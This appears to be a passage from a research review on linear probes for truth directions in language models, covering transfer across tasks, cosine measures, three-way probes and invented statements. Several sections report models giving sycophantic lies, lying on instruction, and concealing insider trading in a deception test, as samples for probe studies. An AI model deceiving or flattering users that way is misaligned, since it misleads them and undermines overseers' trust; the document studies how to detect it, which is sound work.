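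A simpler explanation than the lack of a general truth direction is that a small model may be unable to work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the time it reaches the full stop, without writing down any steps. It would then have no basis for treating 13 as right and 15 as wrong, and a probe for what the model takes to be true should fail. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve the equations, so their results can't distinguish a missing truth direction from missing knowledge. They also point out that the equations differ in length as well as difficulty.

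Their counting tasks are a better test, because they only require facts about cities that the model has probably learned. One task lists two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." True and false statements in this task separate early and almost perfectly, but the model can avoid counting by checking each city separately, as it would for two statements joined with "and". With five cities, it has to count, and the AUROC of a probe trained on the task itself falls to 0.82. Most of the drop comes with the third city, and adding a fourth and fifth makes little difference. True and false statements also separate late and poorly in the hardest task, which has six cities and counts for two countries.

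Transfer is even worse, with the two-city probe reaching an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the five-city task reaches 0.82, so the activations contain some information about whether those statements are true, but not along the direction that works for two cities. Missing knowledge therefore can't fully explain the poor transfer, as it could for the three-operation equations. The five-city probe might use a partial cue specific to that task, or the model might represent the result of counting differently from a recalled fact. In all four models, probes transferred poorly to the harder counting tasks, with or without instructions.

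### Three explanations for the shared direction

The transfer from single-operation equations to city facts without instructions is the arithmetic result that most needs explaining. It has at least three possible explanations, which predict different results for experiments that Poulis and colleagues did not run.

The model may have a common representation of falsity. It would check a sum in one way and a statement about a city in another, but record both results along the same direction. This explanation would best support reading beliefs from activations.

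False sums and other false statements may instead share a signal that a token differs from the one the model predicted. After "37 + 15 =", the model predicts "52", and after "The city of Paris is in", it predicts "France". The direction would then track whether the text matched the prediction. Such a signal is useful for predicting text and doesn't require a concept of truth.

The model may instead have a general signal for errors in text. Such a signal would respond to a wrong sum or a false claim, but perhaps also to a spelling mistake, a bug in a program, or a bad argument for a true conclusion.

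Negated equations would help to distinguish these explanations. "37 + 15 is not 54" is true and contains no error, so it should fall on the true side if the direction represents either falsity or an error signal. If the direction represents a mismatch signal, the statement should probably fall on the false side, because a model may still predict "52" after "37 + 15 is not", just as LLaMA-2-70B predicted "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

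| Explanation | "37 + 15 is not 54" (true) | "37 + 15 is not 52" (false) | Sums the model can't solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common representation of falsity | true side | false side | no separation between right and wrong answers, unless the model has some information about the result |
| Mismatch with an expected token | probably false side | probably true side | the model's own wrong answer falls on the true side |
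| General error signal | true side | false side | only visibly wrong answers fall on the false side |

The existing results provide some evidence against the mismatch explanation. One of the three sets in the transfer test consisted of negated city statements. If the equation probe had detected only whether the last word was expected, it should have ranked many of those statements the wrong way round. A complete reversal on that set would have limited the average AUROC to 0.67, even with perfect scores on the other two. The actual average was 0.96, so the AUROC on the negated statements must have been at least 0.86. By layer 25, the direction found with equations therefore separates true from false city statements even when they contain "not". This doesn't rule out a mismatch signal, since Llama-3.1-8B may predict different words after "not" than LLaMA-2-70B does.

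Testing a probe on negated statements can't show whether it tracks falsity or error, because a false statement is normally also a mistake. A better test would use errors that aren't false statements, such as misspelled words in a true sentence. If a probe trained on equations classified those sentences as false, that would support the error explanation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of transfer among other kinds of truth, such as definitions and facts about fiction, but this fits either explanation.

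### Sums that a model gets wrong

Sums that the model can't solve are harder to interpret, because a model that writes the wrong answer may still have information about the right one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers and chose 800 of them, half of which the model got right. They read its activations at the equals sign, before it wrote its answer. In the late layers, one probe predicted the first digit of the answer the model was about to write and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer, both with over 90% accuracy.

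The probes might have been doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where probes could already decode the digits of the two numbers almost perfectly. If the probes could add, they should have found the correct answer there too, but they succeeded only much deeper in the network. Sun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result, which the model doesn't fully use when it answers.

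Researchers could test the mismatch explanation directly by taking sums that a model gets wrong and showing it each sum twice, once with its own wrong answer and once with the correct one. A mismatch signal should put the model's own answer on the true side, since that is the token it predicted. A representation of falsity might put the correct answer there instead, if it draws on the partial information that Sun and colleagues found.

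In a related experiment, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*) trained models to judge equations differently depending on the name that followed. When the name was "Alice", the models judged the equation correctly. When it was "Bob", they accepted an equation only if the first digit of its answer was one too high, so they labelled 37 + 15 = 62 true and 37 + 15 = 52 false. Probes trained only on Alice's easiest additions mostly tracked the correct answer on Bob's hardest ones. The probes were scored on a scale where 0% means following Bob's labels as well as a probe trained on them, and 100% means following the correct labels as well as a probe trained on those. Logistic regression scored 74% and the difference of averages scored 87%. For subtraction, the scores were 51% and 68%.

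So a probe can detect whether a sum is right even when the model is about to say the opposite. This is evidence against the idea that arithmetic probes detect only the model's upcoming answer, at least in the middle layers that Mallen and colleagues used for these scores. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead. The order of the prompt may also have helped the probes. The name came after the equation, so the model processed the sum before anything indicated that it should answer as Bob, and its ordinary assessment of the sum may have remained.

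Conversely, a model can be able to compute the right answer and still miss an error. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on short word problems with worked solutions. The models often detected that something was wrong when a solution contained "5 + 8 = 16" but ended with Jane having 13 apples. They mostly failed to do so when the solution repeated the mistake and ended with 16 apples. Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly classified only 12% of pairs made up of one such solution and one correct solution, although it could always compute 5 + 8 itself.

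The cause was a set of attention heads in the lower and middle layers that check whether the two written numbers match before the later layers have worked out the sum. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from layer 22 back into layer 1, so that the result was available in time, the models detected most of the repeated mistakes. The heads' error signal therefore depends on visible inconsistency rather than on whether the sum is true. These heads can't explain the results for single equations, which state the answer only once, but similar checks could affect probes on longer worked solutions.

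### Larger models and models that reason

The largest models in the transfer experiments had 9 billion parameters for equations and 70 billion for comparisons. Research on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, mostly addresses a different question, which is whether a probe can detect that the model's own solution is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), probes predicted whether intermediate answers were correct, and were accurate enough to be used to decide when a model could stop reasoning. This reduced the number of tokens by 24% without making the model's answers worse.

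In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish right from wrong solutions that nine models gave to competition-style mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. It was 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B, though only in cross-validation on 100 problems. A probe could achieve these results partly by detecting that a problem is hard, so Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the wrong solutions still had clearly higher error scores. In the reasoning model, their scores were not clearly higher, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

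A probe may also be detecting features visible in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter et al., 2026) compared probes on two Qwen3 reasoning models with a classifier that used eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model rechecked its work. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81, and the text classifier had 0.77 for the larger model and 0.78 for the smaller. No single probe located the step where a solution went wrong better than a rule based only on the solution's length. In the larger model, the main probe also missed 81% of the failures in which one step had made a correct answer practically unreachable. Probes of this kind detect some information about correctness that the text features miss, but much less than their raw scores suggest. None of these experiments on reasoning models tested whether the same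 probe also separates true from false statements about cities.

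## Is there one direction for truth or many?

In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple sums also works on city facts, but one trained on two-city counting statements nearly fails on five-city ones. Results like these have divided researchers. Some think that a capable model has one truth direction, which a probe will find if its training data are varied enough. Others think that models represent correctness separately for each task. The dispute matters for inferring belief because a direction that applied to every subject would be a much better candidate for what the model takes to be true than a collection of unrelated cues.

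### Evidence for a shared direction

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, but it averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, worse than asking the model whether each answer was right (63%).

Liu and colleagues then trained a probe on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested it on eight datasets from three other kinds, including summarising articles and finishing stories. Average accuracy was about 70% in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and 77% in Mistral-7B. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples in each. They see this as support for a universal "truthfulness hyperplane", a flat boundary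 at right angles to a single truth direction that separates true answers from false ones.

This evidence is not very strong. In the LLaMA-2 model, the probe beat asking the model directly by only about five points. The probe also combined the outputs of attention heads from several layers, so it didn't find a direction in the residual stream at any one layer. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, so the probe could have partly learned to recognise GPT-4's writing.

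Bao and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using only simple statements, then tested them on other kinds of text. The probes worked on pairs of statements joined with "and" and, less well for some topics, on pairs joined with "or". They also worked on exam questions, the model's own answers to trivia questions, and questions about a passage in the prompt. When the prompt included five example exam questions with answers, the results were almost the same whether all five answers were correct or only two were. So the probes seem to track the truth of the final answer rather than of all the text before it.

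On the exam questions, these probes had a higher AUROC than probes trained on those questions, which is hard to explain without some shared direction. The model probably represents almost all of the simple statements correctly as true or false, but not all of the exam answers. If so, the exam labels match the model's representations less closely and make worse training data.

Probes could also transfer between datasets because the statements share wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this with a classifier that receives only the words and short phrases in each statement, not the model's activations. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish word meanings, the classifier was right 49% of the time, while Marks and Tegmark's probes were right 97% of the time. But wording does explain one of the probes' failures. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than",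 the classifier got every statement wrong, and the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got 93% wrong.

### Evidence for separate directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets on general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They had another model mark the answers, then trained a probe on each dataset to predict the marks from Qwen's activation at the end of each answer. The probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's answers. The biology and arithmetic probes mostly didn't work outside their own subjects.

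A probe trained on six of the datasets did not work well on the seventh. Neither did the best weighted combination of the six individual probes, or a more complex nonlinear classifier. When Azizian and colleagues pushed each probe to use as few of the 3,584 coordinates as possible, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates. They conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth, which can't be reconciled.

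However, these probes classify the model's own answers, not statements it reads. A model usually gives the answer it ranks highest, so when it answers wrongly, it may have no information that the answer is wrong. A probe then has to rely on signs of uncertainty or difficulty, which may differ between an obscure biology question and a long word problem. By contrast, when the model reads "The city of Paris is in Japan", it has the information needed to reject the claim. Poor transfer between error detectors is therefore weak evidence about how a model represents statements it can recognise as false.

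In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by giving models both right and wrong answers to read. For each kind of question, they used 50 questions to calculate a direction, the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers. In two small models, the directions for science exams, school biology and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. The science exam direction worked on related exam subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

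In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA failed even more sharply on HaluEval, a collection of made-up answers. Their AUROCs were only 0.18 to 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. All three failures involve TruthfulQA, including the one that Liu and colleagues started from, and it may be a special case. Many people believe its wrong answers, so a probe trained on it can't use popularity to identify true answers, while a probe trained elsewhere may rely on popularity and fail on TruthfulQA.

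The same statements can also give different directions in different prompts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the direction for statements about cities presented on their own was almost perpendicular to the direction when the same statements followed a question about whether they were correct. Directions for differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

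Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are partly right. In their "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, with five kinds of statement:

| Kind | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle is a polygon with four sides and four angles. | false |
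| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | true |
| Logical | 99 < 90. | false |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. | false |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information", followed by "This is not wrong." | true |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four sets, each with about 1,200 statements, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand. They adapted the ethical set from an existing collection of everyday moral judgements. They averaged the activations over all of a statement's tokens because this worked better than using only the last token's.

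A probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. This is stronger evidence of shared structure than transfer between cities and Spanish words, because the model has to establish truth in such different ways, checking a definition against what words mean, for instance, and a fictional claim against a story.

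The probes failed on two kinds of lie. To test sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions with no context, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed to be an expert and gave an answer. In 8.5% of cases, the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the user. The researchers paired each of these cases with one in which the same user suggested the model's original answer and the model kept it.

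To create what they call expectation-inverted lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements. They labelled the false statements as honest, because the user had asked for them, and the true statements as lies.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on these lies. Because the expectation-inverted labels are reversed, a probe that still tracked literal truth would score close to 0. A score near 0.55 means the probe separated the statements poorly by either literal truth or the reversed labels, so the instruction to be dishonest seems to have disturbed the separation. Some separation remained, because a probe trained on the reversed labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is a partial reversal.

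The model agrees with the user in both halves of each sycophancy pair, but the user's suggestion conflicts with the model's original answer in only one. A probe trained on these pairs could therefore be detecting the conflict rather than the lie, which would also explain why it doesn't transfer to ordinary false statements.

Finally, Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every domain, including both kinds of lie and some existing tests of deception, such as one in which a model conceals insider trading. This probe worked about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that the single-domain probes had failed to find it. This direction puts false statements on the honest side when the user has asked for falsehoods, so it can't be literal truth and is closer to whether the model is being honest with the user.

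### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction

A probe uses whatever separates its training data, which may be a mixture of general and specific features. Suppose true statements on subject A are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), while on subject B the true ones are at (1, −1) and the false ones at (−1, 1). A probe trained on A points along (1, 1) and gives every statement about B a score of 0, so transfer fails completely. The direction (1, 0) would classify both subjects perfectly. The probe did not find it because both coordinates separate true from false equally well on subject A.

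The same example also shows that a joint probe's success is weak evidence for a single general truth direction. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes subject A vary only along one axis and subject B only along the other. The points haven't changed, but it is now natural to describe them with two unrelated directions, and the "general" direction is just their sum. If a model represents several kinds of correctness along perpendicular directions, the sum of those directions will always work for all of them.

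The results of Azizian and colleagues fit this description. A single probe trained on all seven of their datasets did almost as well on each dataset as a probe trained on that dataset alone, and so did the sum of the seven separate probes. By Ying and colleagues' standard, these data contain a general direction too. The two groups agree about much of the geometry but disagree about whether such a sum counts as a general direction.

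A better test is to leave a whole domain out of training. A sum of unrelated directions wouldn't help with a new domain, but a shared representation would. Liu and colleagues' probe passed this test to a modest degree, and the probes for the model's own answers failed it. Even a probe trained on one of the five kinds of truth passed. The joint probe's success on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies doesn't meet this test, because its training data included both. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions might be sums of specific ones, partly because steering along the general directions didn't make the model's answers more accurate.

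Training on several datasets can still help a great deal. In *The Confidence Manifold*, doing so improved transfer to a set of science questions by 24 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models, but by at most a few points in the older and much smaller GPT-2 models.

### When are two directions alike?

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Azizian and colleagues describe cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal. But two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a cosine of 0.3.

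A bigger problem is that the cosine treats every dimension as equally important. In the data that Ying and colleagues used, fewer than 100 or so of the 8,192 dimensions account for most of the variation. A probe's weights along the others hardly affect its scores, but they can dominate the cosine. The researchers therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, this time calculated over true and false statements together:

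weighted cosine = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes. Suppose w_A = (1, 2) and w_B = (1, −2). The ordinary cosine is

(1 × 1 + 2 × (−2)) / (√5 × √5) = −3/5 = −0.6

so the probes seem to disagree. But suppose the data vary much more along the first coordinate, with Σ = diag(100, 1). The top of the fraction becomes 100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 × (−2) = 96, and the bottom becomes √104 × √104 = 104. The weighted cosine is 96/104, or about 0.92.

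Scores for individual statements show why the weighted figure is more useful. For a statement at (10, 1), probe A gives 12 and probe B gives 8. At (−10, 1), they give −8 and −12. The probes give the second coordinate opposite weights, but that coordinate varies so little that they nearly always classify statements the same way.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ordinary cosines were close to 0 both for pairs with excellent transfer, such as from definitional to empirical statements, and for pairs with poor transfer, such as from sycophantic lies to definitional statements (AUROC 0.60).

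This close fit follows partly from the definition of the weighted cosine, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a dataset's own probe ranks its statements almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with those scores will also rank them well. Calculating the measure also requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so it can't be used to predict how well a probe will transfer to a domain without labels.

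This weakens the argument that perpendicular directions are evidence of more than one truth direction. The near-zero cosines that Armstrong and colleagues report are ordinary cosines, and their science direction transferred to related exam subjects even though it was almost perpendicular to the biology direction in two models. The failures of transfer between biology, arithmetic and general knowledge are direct measurements, so changing the similarity measure does not affect them.

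### Removing directions one at a time

To find general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues developed a method called Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection). It first trains a probe on all the domains and scales its direction to a vector v of length 1. It then removes that direction from every activation x:

new activation = x − (x · v)v

Researchers can look for more than one truth direction by removing a first probe's direction from the model's representations. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). A second probe, trained on what remains, has to use a direction perpendicular to the first. Repeating this gives a series of directions that work across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading cases, and later directions also did well.

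After removing these general directions, and others shared by smaller groups of domains, the researchers trained a new probe on each domain alone. These probes were still accurate on their own domains but close to chance on the others. So a model can have directions that separate true from false statements in only one domain, even when ordinary probes transfer almost perfectly between domains.

The remaining directions transfer poorly partly because the method has already removed most of what transfers. They might also have little to do with truth. Gemini wrote the false statements by altering true ones, and it may have altered definitions in a different style from claims about fiction. A probe could learn the style of the alterations in one domain, classify new statements from the same set accurately, and fail on every other domain.

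In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used a method called LEACE to erase all the information a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth. Probes for that kind fell to chance. Probes retrained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own statements, but some no longer worked on each other's, and which ones failed depended on which kind the researchers had erased. In a simple model of these results, most of the shared information lay in directions common to between three and six kinds of truth. This fits a set of overlapping directions better than a single universal direction with a few local additions.

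### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model. Ying and colleagues tested probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth on sycophantic lies, using models from before and after this stage. The AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

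So post-training seems to move sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods. In Qwen models, the effect appeared only when the researchers restricted the size of the probe's weights more strongly, so it may depend partly on the type of probe. They suggest that this shift could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. However, the experiment doesn't establish whether the shift or the sycophancy came first, and training that rewards agreement with users could produce both.

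Other kinds of training don't necessarily make truth directions diverge. Laubrock's comparison suggested that fine-tuning brought affirmative and negated statements closer to a common direction. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on a LLaMA-2 model, then fine-tuned the model to judge whether answers were correct. The probe's direction still worked on the fine-tuned model, where its accuracy rose from 69% to 75%.

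### More than one dimension at a time

Even for simple facts in a single format, truth may involve several directions. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to true and false statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They then searched for directions that would turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements when added to the activations, and "Yes" into "No" for true statements when removed, with little effect on the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

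They looked for sets of perpendicular directions v₁ to v_k such that every mixture

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λ_k v_k, with no λ below zero

would also control the answer. These mixtures form a cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The researchers tested random mixtures from each cone and measured how often removing one made a model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one:

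| Model | Single direction | Five-dimensional cone | Lowest rate for any size of cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 100% | 27% | 27% (five dimensions) |
| Qwen 3B | 99% | 65% | 45% (two dimensions) |
| Qwen 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% (all sizes) |
| Gemma 9B | 100% | 97% | 97% (five dimensions) |
| Qwen 14B | 100% | 100% | 91% (four dimensions) |

The larger models have at least five perpendicular directions of this kind. Yu and colleagues interpret them as dimensions of the model's representation of truth, but they probably don't all encode the same information about whether a statement is true. If they did, the model should still answer correctly using the other four after one is removed. The model may need all of them together to answer correctly, or the search may have found several ways to interfere with how the model converts that information into "Yes" or "No".

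Vicidomini proposes that the number of dimensions a model uses to represent truth depends on what the model knows. Vicidomini tests this by comparing two ways of classifying statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. One uses the main direction in which the representations of matched true and false statements differ, and the other uses a probe fitted to the labels.

| Statements | Main direction | Fitted probe | Gap |
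|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts that the model can complete | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| Broader set, of which the model can complete 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Broader set mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

On this view, the truth signal for a known fact is concentrated in one direction, while the signal for an unknown fact is spread over many. The difference between 0.051 and 0.062 is too small to support much, especially since the first row is based on only 45 pairs of statements. Vicidomini also reports that, within each model family, the gap shrinks as the models know more facts. Two Llama models fit this pattern, but the Gemma-2-2B and Granite models do not. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B completes slightly fewer facts than the base version but has a much smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098), and the Granite model that knows more has a slightly larger gap.

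The gap shows only that the main direction of difference isn't the best one for classification. It doesn't directly measure how many dimensions are involved, because the fitted probe is linear and so also scores each statement along a single direction. The gap could arise because truth involves several directions, or because unrelated variation adds noise, as in the earlier example where correcting for covariance improved a probe.

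The jump to 0.203 is better evidence that the truth direction changes with the material. The direction also seems to vary from one category of fact to another in much the same way in models from different companies. Vicidomini found a separate direction for each category in 14 small models and recorded which categories had similar directions. The pattern of similarities agreed across all 91 pairs of models, with an average correlation of about 0.8 after correction for measurement noise. The pattern was absent from the token vectors before the first layer, so it must arise as the models process the sentences.

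## Where do statements that are neither true nor false fall?

Researchers trained almost all the probes described so far on statements known to be true or false, such as claims about cities or sums. Models also process text with no known truth value, including claims about places that don't exist, lines from novels and sentences like "This sentence is false". A probe with two classes still labels all of this text true or false.

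### Why a score near the boundary is hard to interpret

A linear probe converts any activation into a probability of "true", whether the text is "The city of Riga is in Latvia" or "Good morning". It has no output that means the model has no view. A score of 0.5 comes closest, but a statement can get that score for several reasons. The model may never have learned the relevant fact. The statement may be ambiguous, like "Columbia is in Maryland", which is true of one Columbia but false of the one in South Carolina. Or the text may have nothing to do with truth, with an activation at right angles to the probe's direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add that the probe may be bad at separating statements of that kind.

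A statement that is neither true nor false can fall far from the boundary, on either side. Training sets the boundary to separate known true statements from known false ones, and the activation for a statement without a truth value may be unlike any of theirs.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trace these problems to three assumptions behind most truth probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis, so that

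P(statement) = 1 − P(negation)

They prefer three categories. A statement is true for the model if the model's support for it passes some threshold, false if the model's support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short.

The equation itself is correct for any consistent set of probabilities. With both thresholds at 0.9, a statement with probability 0.5 would count as neither true nor false. But a single number can't distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence. For example, someone who knows a lot about coins but nothing about the invented towns of Staakess and Norminsk might think it 50% likely that a fair coin will land heads and 50% likely that Staakess is bigger than Norminsk.

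The second assumption is that the labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never read about Bissau has no basis for rejecting it, and a probe trained on that label partly learns what people know. The third assumption is that the last token carries the whole signal. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied such probes to earlier tokens, the probes confidently classified words like "the" and "of" as true or false, before the sentence had made any claim.

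### A probe with a third answer

Their alternative, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), uses the activations for every token in a statement. To build a detector for true statements, it first fits a linear classifier under the assumption that each true statement contains at least one token that indicates truth, while other statements contain none. It then selects the highest-scoring tokens and keeps only those in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". Finally, it trains an ordinary linear classifier on individual tokens, with the chosen ones as positive examples.

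Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train similar detectors for false statements and for statements that are neither, then convert the three scores z into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z) over the three classes)

Scores of 0 for true, 0 for false and 2 for neither give probabilities of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. If all three detectors score 0, each class gets a probability of about 0.33. The probe can therefore distinguish evidence that a statement is neither true nor false from a lack of evidence for any class, which a two-way probe can't do.

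The method also uses conformal prediction, which lets a probe abstain. The researchers set aside about a fifth of the statements to choose a cut-off that the correct label passes in, say, 90% of cases. For a new statement, the method returns every label that passes. One label is a confident answer, several mean the probe is uncertain, and none means the statement is too unusual to classify. The 90% guarantee holds only if new statements resemble those used to set the cut-off.

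Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They wrote 7,252 statements about cities, 6,903 about what medicines treat and 8,500 about word meanings. In each set, between 14% and 41% of the statements are neither true nor false because they are about invented things. One example is "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago". A program generated the names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones, and the researchers discarded any that turned out to exist, which left 219 of the 500 city names.

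Two-way probes often confidently classified statements that are neither true nor false as one or the other, even when conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. The three-way probe did much better on new statements from the same dataset and on the other datasets. The comparison favours the three-way probe because, unlike the two-way probes, it was trained on invented statements. A simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well in this comparison, so much of the improvement comes from adding the third class. Pooling over tokens helped mainly when the probe had to classify whole sentences or transfer to another subject.

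### Are true and false opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the directions that detect true and false statements should have a cosine of −1, but the directions they found were less opposed than that. The effective rank of the directions averaged 1.93 for their probe, where 1 means the directions lie along a single line and 2 means they are equally long and at right angles.

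The result may have a simpler explanation. Each detector separates one class from both of the others, so the position of the invented statements affects both directions. Suppose true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1.73), which makes an equilateral triangle. Truth and falsehood are exact mirror images here. The direction from the other two classes to the true one is

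(1, 0) − (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, −0.87)

and the corresponding direction for false statements is (−1.5, −0.87). Their cosine is −0.5, and on the usual definition their effective rank is 1.93, the same as the reported figure. That match may be a coincidence. But if the invented statements were at (0, 0), halfway between true and false, the cosine would be −1. So the measurements are good evidence that invented statements lie off the line between true and false, and weak evidence that truth and falsehood are themselves asymmetric.

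### Does the third signal mean that the model has no view?

The "neither" detector might respond to improbable names instead of missing knowledge. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that models assigned to the names in these statements. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave their tokens an average probability of 0.24 in true city statements, 0.23 in false ones and only 0.02 in invented ones. A detector for improbable names would therefore do well on this dataset even if it detected nothing about whether the model has a view.

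A better test would use familiar names in claims that the model can't assess. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts that date from after a model's training. If the detector classified a statement about last month's election in France as neither true nor false, unfamiliar words couldn't explain the result.

### Contradictions and paradoxes

A statement can also lack a truth value because of its logic. "This sentence is false" contains only familiar words, but it is false if it is true and true if it is false. A contradiction such as "The object is entirely red and not red", however, is simply false.

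In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical examples. Each example had a standard version, three rewordings and a coherent control, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle" for the square circle. The model had to label each prompt coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It labeled 55% of them correctly and called 58 of the 85 paradoxical.

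Probes on the activation just before the answer separated coherent from incoherent prompts with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for the two classes, so always answering "incoherent" would score 0.5, even though 80% of the prompts were incoherent. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the text scored at most 0.54.

However, every coherent prompt was a control, so the probe may have detected something about how Lee wrote the controls. It may instead have detected the verdict the model was about to give. A probe that detected only whether that verdict was "coherent" would have scored about 0.67, but one that detected how likely the model was to give that verdict might have scored higher. Lee's probes also put contradictions and paradoxes in the same class, so they can't show whether "This sentence is false" falls on the true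 side of a truth direction, on the false side or away from both.

### Relabelling invented and fictional claims

Dies and colleagues used a different method to compare invented claims with familiar fiction. They first trained a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else: false statements, invented statements, random vectors with the same overall statistics as real activations, and fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They then moved one of these groups into the "true" class, retrained the probe and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true.

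They describe these losses as retracted beliefs, but only the probe changes, while the model and its activations stay the same. The losses therefore measure how far the probe's boundary has to move to include the new group.

The first version of the study covered 16 models and a 2026 revision covered 21. The table gives the share of true statements lost:

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
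|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 16 models | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Fictional, 16 models | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random vectors, 16 models | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Invented, 21 models | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Fictional, 21 models | 2.1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Random vectors, 21 models | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

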